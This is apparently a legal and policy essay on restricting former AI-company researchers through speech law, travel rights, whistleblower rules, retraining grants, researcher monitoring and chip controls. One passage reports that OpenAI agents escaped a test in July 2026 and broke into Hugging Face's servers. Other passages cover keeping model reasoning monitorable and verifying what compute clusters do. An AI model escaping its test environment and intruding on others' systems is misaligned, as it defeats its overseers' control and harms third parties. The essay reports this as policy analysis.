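The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, so a ban on publishing or teaching is much harder to defend than a ban on running experiments. The leading dispute over this distinction was about encryption.

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, along with instructions and the source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department classed encryption software as a weapon and told him he needed an export licence. After he sued in 1995, the department said it restricted the code and the instructions but not the paper.

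In *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1996), Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was a *prior restraint*, a measure that stops speech in advance. The government moved encryption to a different set of export rules, some of which exempted printed material, but Patel ruled against those too. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, she thought it made little sense to treat print and electronic publication differently.

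The government appealed and lost by two votes to one. Fletcher (1999), writing for the majority, objected that the rules required scientists to get a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. Internet Library reports that Judge Bright, who joined Fletcher, also saw merit in the dissent, which regarded source code mainly as a tool for operating computers.

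The decision in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* does not bind later courts, because the appeal court withdrew its opinion when a majority of its judges voted to rehear the case (Hug 1999). Mark and Scher instead say the reason is that the government withdrew the case before it could reach the Supreme Court, but the opinion had already been withdrawn. The government relaxed its encryption controls early in 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

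The export rules restricted what Bernstein could publish, but he could freely run Snuffle on his own computer. The model statute, by contrast, would stop the academic from running a training experiment but let her publish an idea she had not tested.

### The hydrogen bomb article

*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) is a rare case in which a court blocked the publication of an article. Howard Morland, a journalist, had used open sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb is designed, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his account. The government asked for an injunction under the law on Restricted Data, which applies even to private discoveries.

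Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction against publishing the article. He accepted that nobody could use it to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country to get one sooner. About six months later a newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether Warren was right.

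Mark and Scher use the case to argue that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint". Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. They say the government could defend one only by proving that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They take this test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War.

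The argument is sound for papers by people who never worked for a licensed developer, but it is overstated. The phrase about irreparable damage comes from a concurring opinion that only two justices signed. The court's own short opinion held that the government had not met its heavy burden, but did not define that burden. A judge who feared an AI paper as much as Warren feared the article would therefore have more freedom to block it than Mark and Scher imply.

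Classification also does not always restrain speech in advance, because a law could let the academic publish and prosecute her afterwards. Courts would not treat that as a prior restraint. She would still have a strong defence, because the law would punish her for the content of her writing. The government would have to show that the law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary, a test called *strict scrutiny*. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court applied a demanding test in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) and still upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. But the justices stressed that the ban left independent advocacy alone, and they did not suggest that Congress could extend it to domestic organisations. The decision might support a ban on coaching a hostile foreign developer, but gives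 little support to a ban on lectures at Stanford.

Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That makes the danger from AI less speculative, but it does not show that a paper on cheaper training would cause immediate harm, which the government would have to prove.

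### Running an experiment

The table sets out how American courts would probably treat five things the founder or the academic might do.

| Activity | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Running a training experiment | Conduct, which Congress can restrict for a good reason |
| Writing training code without running it | Partly speech, so a ban would be at risk |
| Giving the code to colleagues who will run it | Partly speech, but courts often allow limits on what code does |
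| Publishing a paper or the code | Speech, with the strongest protection if the law requires permission first |
| Teaching methods that others have published | Speech, and almost impossible to forbid |

Mark and Scher provide some support for the first row. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers read and discuss them, but not the model weights produced by running them, because nobody reads weights as a message. They also list cases in which courts upheld limits on software because of what it did. In one, an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor argued that code was speech, but the court let the prosecution go ahead.

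The academic would reply that scientists run experiments to find things out, so banning experiments indirectly bans what they would later publish. This objection is better here than against rules on dangerous viruses, where it is weak because a virus can escape from a laboratory before anyone writes a paper. A $14,000 training run does no damage by itself, and the government would be forbidding it mainly because somebody might learn something useful. A judge who accepted this argument could require the same strong justification as for a ban on publishing.

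The government's best argument is that a working method lets people build dangerous systems cheaply and outside the limits on computing power, whether or not anyone publishes it. This argument is stronger against the founder, who plans to sell his method to people who will use it, than against the academic, who wants only a result to report. The law would be easier to defend in court if Congress covered the founder and exempted small academic experiments, but the exemption would let the academic continue the leakage the law was meant to stop.

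### Consent

People with clearances, such as Frank Snepp at the CIA, agreed to their lifelong duties and could have refused the job. A researcher at an AI company made her promises to the company. If a statute barred her from restricted research, the government could not defend it as enforcing an agreement, because she never accepted that duty.

Even government employees keep some free speech rights. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on most federal employees accepting pay for articles and speeches, even on subjects unrelated to their jobs.

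If Congress required new hires at licensed developers to sign a similar agreement with the government, the validity of their consent could still be challenged. Courts limit which rights the government can make people give up in exchange for a benefit. Every licensed developer would also have to require the agreement, so a researcher could refuse to sign only by staying out of the field.

### Leaving the country

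The model statute lets the emigrant leave but limits what he may do abroad, whereas China's reported travel approvals stop listed researchers from leaving. International law treats the right to leave separately. Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own". A state may restrict this right only by law and where necessary for national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others.

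The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, reads the exception narrowly. In 1999 it wrote that a state may not stop someone from leaving the country merely because he holds state secrets, and that any restriction must be proportionate and no more intrusive than necessary. A government that kept an AI researcher from leaving only because he knew a valuable training method would almost certainly fail this test. It would have a better case for stopping someone it had caught taking files to a hostile military.

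In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a retired officer whom Russia had barred from foreign travel because he knew military secrets. The judges observed that he could pass on secrets without going abroad. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a researcher who can explain a method in a video call.

Article 12 would be hard to enforce in the countries that matter most for AI. The United States has ratified the treaty but declared that its courts cannot apply these articles directly, and China has signed it without ratifying it. The US Supreme Court also treats foreign travel as part of the liberty that due process protects, but in *Haig v. Agee* (1981) it let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad.

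If Congress wanted the model statute to cover the work of a researcher who had moved abroad, it would have to say so expressly, because courts otherwise assume that American laws apply only within the United States. The statute could then bind American citizens abroad, though the government might be unable to arrest them until they returned.

### Europe

European law protects the choice of work more directly than American law does. Article 15 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the right to pursue a freely chosen occupation, and Article 13 protects scientific research. Governments can limit both rights, but the limits must be proportionate, which is a harder test to meet than the American one, which requires only a rational reason. In 1990 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled for a commercial agent whose contract barred him from competing for two years without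 pay. A German version of the model statute would therefore be much more likely to survive a court challenge if it provided pay for the people it barred.

The closest European case concerned former KGB officers in Lithuania. A law that took effect in 1999 barred them from many private-sector jobs for ten years, including in banking and telecommunications. In *Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found the ban disproportionate, partly because the law had not properly defined the jobs it covered or connected them to any danger. The model statute's ban has a clearer purpose and lasts only two years, but it could still be found disproportionate if it covered everyone who ever worked for a licensed developer.

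### The equally able outsider

Suppose the founder and a graduate student each want to start a company that looks for cheaper training methods, with the same idea, skill and investor. Under the model statute, the founder would go to prison for going ahead, but the student would not. The research is just as dangerous when the student does it, and if it is not dangerous enough to forbid, the founder loses two years of his career because of where he used to work.

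The reply is that the founder has seen methods, failed experiments and unpublished results that the student has not. He learned them at a company that the government licensed because of its importance, and he was probably well paid. It is reasonable to ask more of people who have had that access, as governments do of officials with clearances.

This reply justifies treating former staff differently only with respect to research they had access to. It would not support barring a product designer who never saw the research, or barring a specialist in one method from working on another that his old employer had never tried. It also weakens over time, since some of what the founder knows will leak or go out of date.

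The reply also does not make the law effective. Suppose 50 former staff each have a 4% chance of finding an important method in a year, while 1,000 outsiders each have a 0.5% chance. Each former staff member is eight times as likely to succeed as an outsider. But on average the former staff would find two methods a year and the outsiders five, so the law would stop only two of the seven.

Courts would probably accept the distinction if they saw the statute as ordinary regulation, because a legislature may address one part of a problem at a time. Mark and Scher likewise do not expect equal-protection claims against limits on releasing models to succeed. The result could change under strict scrutiny. If the government claims it must silence one group but lets others publish the same thing, a court may suspect that the danger is less serious than the government says.

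### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A bar on former staff could also make it harder for outsiders to examine what AI companies do. The evaluator in case (d) depends on insiders who are willing to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how easily such conversations can become a disciplinary matter.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to preserve "monitorability", or keeping a model's written reasoning readable so people can check what it is doing. All three had warned colleagues about new model designs that might be more capable but harder to monitor.

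On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's newest model used such a design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

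OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders refer to a breach that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

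The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* gives the reasons they say they received. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though he says communicating with METR was his job. Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told she had accessed an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message.

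The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three allegedly mishandled, and they say it never gave them a written explanation. Three different reasons could mean three separate breaches, or that the company was looking for an excuse. OpenAI would have a motive to hide retaliation, as Understanding AI observes, but the researchers also have a motive to deny a leak.

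The effect on other staff does not depend on the answer. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups. On 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal, and requested a reply by 13 November (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). No reply appears to be public.

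Under the model statute, a dispute like this could lead to a criminal investigation instead of an argument about company policy. Suppose the evaluator joins METR and trains two small models, one with an old design and one with a new design, to see whose reasoning people can follow more easily. If the new design also gets more capability from the same computing power, her old employer could report her for restricted research. A definition based on her intention would probably protect her in court, but only after the authorities had examined her experiments and perhaps her phone.

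### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain staff who report a danger. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the Act protects all employees who report violations of it. When the report concerns a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, the Act protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under California Labor Code section 1107, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

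The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not conversations with METR or Redwood. Korbak, Balesni and Wang might be able to use it if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for warning managers about a danger they reasonably believed was catastrophic.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further, covering "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider this much broader than SB 53, because federal courts applying the same wording have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The bill would also protect former employees and independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed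 it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The bill would void contract terms that sign away these rights. In 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to accept a lifelong ban on criticising the company or lose their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, though OpenAI later backed down. But Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that the bill would not protect disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups. They think a limit like this is sensible, because otherwise a disgruntled employee could give technical secrets to a competitor and claim to be whistleblowing.

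The evaluator would therefore be safest reporting her concerns to a government office, and least safe working for an outside organisation and speaking in public, as in case (d). These laws also protect people from their employers, but not from prosecution. If Congress passed the model statute, it would have to write a separate exemption for safety testing and for reports to officials. Without one, a researcher who proved a danger by experiment could be protected from dismissal and still go to prison.

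## Ways to close the gap without barring people from jobs

A government could try to reduce leakage without restricting which jobs former staff take. It could pay researchers to stay or change field, keep track of where they work, apply the research limit to everyone who does restricted research, or control the large clusters of chips that frontier training needs.

### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

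When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, tens of thousands of weapons scientists lost their work or much of their pay. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to pay these scientists for civilian research.

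The centre did not open until March 1994. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, blame much of the delay on a dispute between President Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament. An AI scheme that took as long would miss most of the people it was meant for, since a founder with investors waiting might decide within weeks of a new rule.

Scientists applied to the ISTC in teams, and their own government had to approve each proposal. The funding countries then checked whether the science was good, how many of the team had worked on weapons, and whether the results could help a weapons programme. American officials turned down a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. An AI fund would face similar problems, since a project to make training more reliable might also make it cheaper.

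The ISTC paid the scientists directly and tax-free. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), senior scientists received $20–22 a day, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. ISTC's *Annual Report 2012* lists 2,764 projects worth $868 million between 1994 and 2012, including $541 million in grants to 75,180 scientists. The grants averaged about $7,200 per scientist, or roughly 340 days' pay at the rate reported in 2001.

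Most of the work was part-time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent four and a half months or less on them, and auditors had no right to track what they did for the rest of the year. Many still worked at weapons institutes. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never applied, so the programme could not reach some of the people who most worried Western governments.

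### Whether the grants worked

The best evidence comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, report that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The figure was 12% among scientists who had received Western grants and 25% among those who had not, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball. A conference paper from the same project, also titled *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports in its abstract that grants from Russian sources made no such difference.

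If Western grants caused the whole difference, they were cheap. The ISTC's projects cost about $11,500 per scientist, so funding 100 scientists would cost $1.15 million. If that led 13 of them to lose interest in working for a hostile state, it would cost about $90,000 for each scientist dissuaded.

But the grants may not have caused all of it. The ISTC chose its projects partly on merit, and scientists who could win a grant may already have had better prospects at home. Rejected applicants would make a fairer comparison, but they made up only 12% of the sample, or about 72 people. The published summary also combines them with scientists who never applied. The survey measured what people said they would consider, and grant recipients had a reason to sound loyal. The ISTC programme paid for the survey to evaluate its own work, and Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the researchers out of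 its institutes. GAO (2001) told Congress that programmes of this kind had difficulty proving they prevented the spread of weapons expertise.

Critics argued that the money did harm. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011) reports that American investigators found the money had helped weapons institutes recruit young scientists and keep staff who might otherwise have moved to the West. Congress also learned that some institutes receiving American aid were working with Iran's nuclear programme. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw from the centre, which its ambassador in Washington said had accomplished its mission. The centre has since moved to Kazakhstan.

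The US Department of Energy ran a similar programme with weaker checks on who received the money. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined projects involving about 6,450 scientists and found that more than half did not claim any weapons experience. It recommended verifying participants' backgrounds and deciding when scientists no longer needed support. An AI fund would need similar checks, because students might otherwise take up research on training efficiency in order to be paid to stop.

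### Grants against startup shares

The ISTC's $20 a day was five times the average wage. A government that wanted to outbid investors for AI researchers would have to pay far more. Offering each of the 150 most important researchers $1 million a year on top of their salaries would cost $150 million a year. If the offer changed the minds of 13% of them, as the ISTC's grants may have done, it would keep about 20 people from leaving, at a cost of $7.5 million a year for each.

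The founder in case (a) would probably not be one of them. A tenth of a company valued at $6 billion, as Flapping Airplanes was, would be worth $600 million on paper, more than any plausible grant would pay. But he has to recruit engineers, who would receive far fewer shares. An engineer whose shares had a 5% chance of paying $20 million might prefer a certain $1 million, which is the same on average without the risk. Grants could therefore make it harder for the founder to hire, even if he turned one down himself.

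Money may also matter less than the work on offer. When Levine asked laboratory heads what would most influence a move, more of them chose collaborators than state research funding. A government could offer a whole team a new subject, such as how models deceive their users, along with good colleagues and a large allocation of computing power. That might appeal to many signatories of the July letter, but it would appeal less to someone who cared mainly about efficient training. Scher and colleagues cite the German rocket engineers whom the United States hired after the Second World War as a precedent for paying experts to serve the state's interests, but those engineers were paid to continue in their field, not to change subjects.

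The critics' complaint about Russian institutes also applies to AI. A developer could use public money to keep its efficiency team together, ready to resume its research when the rule ended. That would be acceptable if the government wanted a short pause, but not if it hoped the know-how would fade.

### Keeping track of researchers

Article IX of the MIRI treaty draft, which covers how countries would check that the research had stopped, relies heavily on watching people. It proposes interviewing researchers who used to do restricted work or who now work in neighbouring areas, monitoring their employment, and placing auditors permanently inside high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to do AI research. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could attend to prevent misconduct. The version on the book's website, If Anyone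 Builds It's *Article IX*, would have an international agency conduct the interviews and supply the auditors, and would extend the monitoring to researchers' "whereabouts".

The plan depends on there being few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They reached this figure by adding up the contributors named in the papers or announcements for six models:

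| Model | Named contributors |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 559 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 168 |
| Total | 2,708 |

They then nearly doubled the total to account for Anthropic, xAI and others that do not publish such lists. In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) gave a lower figure of 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff at the top companies.

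These are rough guesses. Contributor lists can include people who only tested a product, or leave out someone whose method the team used without crediting her. The Gemini and Llama lists date from 2024, and the companies have hired many people since.

Scher and colleagues think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. As evidence, they cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of computing power to develop a frontier model. That is one executive's opinion about who can run a huge project, and someone who couldn't run one might still discover a cheaper way to train models.

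### What the monitoring would find

Suppose 50 of the 5,000 secretly continue restricted research, and interviewers correctly suspect 80% of them but wrongly suspect 5% of everyone else. The interviewers would flag 40 offenders and about 250 innocent people, few enough for a determined agency to investigate. Now suppose they interview everyone who attends the top AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues estimate is 70,000 people, and there are still only 50 offenders. They would flag the same 40 offenders and about 3,500 innocent people. Monitoring works much better if the government already knows whom to watch, but it would then miss newcomers like the founders of Flapping Airplanes.

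Embedded auditors could see more than interviewers because they could read code and attend meetings. As a precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. But unlike a power plant, a 20-person startup can move to a different office every few months, and placing two auditors in each of several hundred small companies would be expensive.

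The ISTC is a weaker precedent for monitoring than Scher and colleagues suggest. They cite it as an example of tracking the employment of people in a dangerous field, but the centre knew little about what its scientists did outside its projects. An AI agency could likewise miss a researcher who had an ordinary job and ran experiments at night.

In his talk, Scher called verification of a research ban one of the plan's weak points. He also warned that watching people is useful only while people do most of the research. If one person can direct a hundred AI agents, an agency would have to watch what the agents do, and it would learn very little from the person's job title.

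### Privacy and abuse

A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the world's leading AI researchers, with their employers and locations, to decide whom to recruit or threaten. In the interviews, a Chinese official who asked an American specialist about her work might learn a method that her employer had kept secret, and if she refused to answer, she might look guilty.

Governments could also misuse the information at home. Records of the evaluator's meetings and movements might reveal which employees of a licensed developer had spoken to her. Some OpenAI staff were already afraid to talk to outside groups after the company searched for the source of a leak, and a government with records of such meetings could frighten many more.

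Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course is riskier. Under Article IX, officials are to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible when they report to the treaty's executive council, but this does not limit what a national agency may do with the records it collects. The article also sets no end date for monitoring, so someone who left the field at 30 could still be monitored at 60.

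In his talk, Scher also addressed the objection that such controls would take away freedom of movement. He replied that the United States already works hard to stop intelligence and military staff from defecting to its enemies, and could apply similar methods to AI. But those staff accepted government posts and clearances, which most AI researchers have not done.

A legislature could reduce the danger considerably by collecting less information about former researchers. Employers could report each one's job and project once a year for two years, and the law could require officials to get a court order to learn more. Location would be the easiest detail to give up, because a researcher can run an experiment from anywhere with an internet connection, so where she is usually reveals little about her work. It might still expose a secret project if, for example, eight former teammates all moved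 to the same remote town.

### A limit on everyone who does the work

A government could avoid most questions about where researchers used to work by banning restricted research for everyone, as Article VIII does. A founder who left an AI company and an equally able graduate student would face the same rule, and nobody would have to trace an idea to a former employer. The law would also make it harder to raise money, since most investors will not fund a company whose main project is a crime. Scher and colleagues expect such a ban to matter because "most researchers want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens".

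The main burden falls on small startups and university researchers, who were never the problem. A licensed developer with 1,500 researchers could assign ten of them to deal with the regulator and lose less than 1% of its research staff. A 20-person startup that assigned one would lose 5%, and a professor with five students would have to do the paperwork herself. Delay could be worse than the paperwork. If officials took 60 days to rule on an idea, a doctoral student who tried ten ideas one after another would spend 600 days waiting. Most university work on training methods has nothing to do with frontier models, but officials would have to review each project to find that out.

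The draft treaty lets researchers ask whether their work is restricted, and permits research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. A legislature could go further and exempt small experiments. Arms control has a precedent for leaving out activities that are hard to detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground nuclear tests, which other countries had trouble identifying.

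The compute limit for the exemption is hard to set. Exempting runs of up to 10^21 FLOP, which cost about $1,400 each at the illustrative price used earlier, would free most student projects from the rules, but it would also exempt the founder's test runs, which were exactly that size. A lower limit would keep his runs under the rules but bring back much of the burden on universities.

### A limit that follows a team

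A narrower law could extend a limit on a licensed developer to an organisation where its former researchers work together again. It might apply when three or more people who worked on the same restricted project at the developer in the past two years now work together on the same subject. Those people could still take any job, and could work together on other subjects.

American labour law already has a similar rule. In *Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB* (1987), a new textile company had taken over much of a closed company's equipment and hired mostly that company's former workers. The Supreme Court held that the new company had to bargain with the workers' old union because the business had in substance continued under another name. A duty to negotiate is much milder than a ban on research, but the case shows that a court can decide whether a new company continues an old one without requiring common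 ownership.

This approach would affect almost no universities or startups. It would also target team departures, which probably cause the most leakage. In the earlier example of an eight-person team, a founder who stayed below the limit of three could bring one colleague, so the new company would have no one from the old team in at least two of the four areas of know-how.

A founder could get around a team rule in several ways. He could keep the third team member outside the company as a paid adviser, or split the team between two companies that exchange results. The law could address both arrangements by counting contractors and partners, but it could not deal with unpaid advice or talented newcomers. He could also hire one specialist from each of three developers, who would never have worked on the same project. A team rule would make a spinout weaker and slower to start, but it would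 not stop determined people from doing the research.

### Control of large computing clusters

The fourth approach is to control AI chips instead of restricting researchers. Scher said in his talk that one H100, a common AI chip, uses about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a small city. He guessed that only about three factories make the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors could therefore record new chips as they leave the factory and track them to supervised data centres.

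They would then have to check what the chips were doing. One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange data, while running a finished model requires much less exchange, so slow connections would mostly prevent training. Inspectors could also repeat a small sample of the owner's declared work to see whether they got the same result. Scher described this research as early-stage. Chips that report their own activity would be better still, but an owner with a government's resources might tamper with them.

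Small groups of chips would remain outside the system. In his talk, Scher suggested a limit equivalent to eight H100s, which he priced at $200,000 to $300,000, while the later treaty draft refers to 16. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier price example, 16 chips could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and a run of 10^24 FLOP in about five years. The founder could do a lot of small-scale research without supervision, but he could not train anything near today's frontier.

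### Research that needs large experiments

How much leakage this would prevent depends on whether researchers can trust what they learn from small experiments, which varies by type of research.

Work on using each chip more fully needs the least compute. A team can measure the benefit of a program like Flapping Airplanes' megakernel on a single chip, and will often get a similar benefit per chip when it uses a thousand. The team needs a large cluster only to work on problems that arise between chips, such as slow connections and frequent faults.

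A researcher also needs little computing power to start developing methods for improving a finished model, because she can download an open model that someone else trained. She would need much more computing power to find out whether a method still helped a model far more capable than any she could download.

Changes to a model's design, or to the way it learns, are harder to judge. A method can look excellent in a small model and be useless in a large one, or the reverse. Researchers therefore test at several sizes and extend the trend. Suppose a method cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 1.5 in runs of 10^19 FLOP, 2 at 10^20 and 2.7 at 10^21. The saving grows by about a third with each tenfold increase, so if the trend continued it would be more than sixfold at 10^24. Another method might save factors of 3, 2.2 and 1.6 at the same three sizes. It would look better in the smallest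 test, but if its trend continued, it would increase the computing power needed at 10^24. At the illustrative price, the three tests of each method would cost about $1,600 in total.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, which is a real example of the first pattern. The study extrapolated from smaller experiments, so it is evidence that small tests can reveal such a gain, but weaker evidence of how large the gain becomes. A trend that holds across three model sizes can also fail at the fourth. Training may become unstable in a large model for reasons that never appeared in a small one, and only someone with a large cluster would find out.

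The most direct evidence suggests that computing limits would still allow much algorithmic research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogued 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the resources used to develop them. About half could have been developed under a limit of eight H100s, the limit Scher's talk proposed. The methods that did need substantial resources needed more each year, so a cap might prevent a larger share of future work. But developers may have used large clusters simply because they had them, and people forced to economise might manage with less.

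Even so, anyone who wants to train a frontier model with a method developed on a few chips needs a large cluster. Officials who approve large training runs could ask which new methods each run uses. That would give a government some control over the use of the academic's results after publication, which none of the restrictions on people provide. It would also put pressure on the founder, because his customers need large clusters even if he does not.

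Controls on chips become weaker as training methods improve. A year of work on 16 chips is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the MIRI draft's ceiling. If methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after about 18 months, a year of work on the same hidden chips could match a 10^24 FLOP run that used the original methods. A method for training one model across many small clusters over the internet would weaken the controls even faster. Article VIII would ban research on such methods, but a government that controlled only chips would leave people free to pursue it.

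Research agents add another difficulty. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously contribute much to building more powerful ones, but by July 2026 leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, a supervised data centre could produce restricted research without training any models. Inspectors would then have to examine what the data centre's customers ask the models to do, which raises much the same privacy problems as monitoring the researchers.

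### The four departures

The table shows the probable effect of each measure if a government used it alone. It lists the two kinds of limit on the research separately because they apply to different people.

| Measure | (a) Founder | (b) Academic | (c) Emigrant | (d) Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay people to stay or change field | Probably can't outbid his investors, but may keep engineers from joining him | May persuade her to change subject | May keep him at home unless a foreign developer offers more | Could fund her testing |
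| Keep track of people | Shows where he works, but not what he is working on | Adds little, since she publishes | Depends on his new country's cooperation | May expose her sources |
| Limit the research everywhere | Stops the project if inspectors find it | Stops the project unless the law exempts small experiments | Stops the work only if his new country has the same limit | No effect unless her tests involve restricted methods |
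| Limit that follows a team | Stops the project if enough of his old team joins him | No effect if she leaves alone | No effect if he leaves alone, or if the law stops at the border | Usually no effect |
| Control large clusters | Allows small experiments but not frontier training | Allows most of her work, but officials can restrict large runs that use it | Little effect if his new employer has unsupervised chips | May require approval for large tests |
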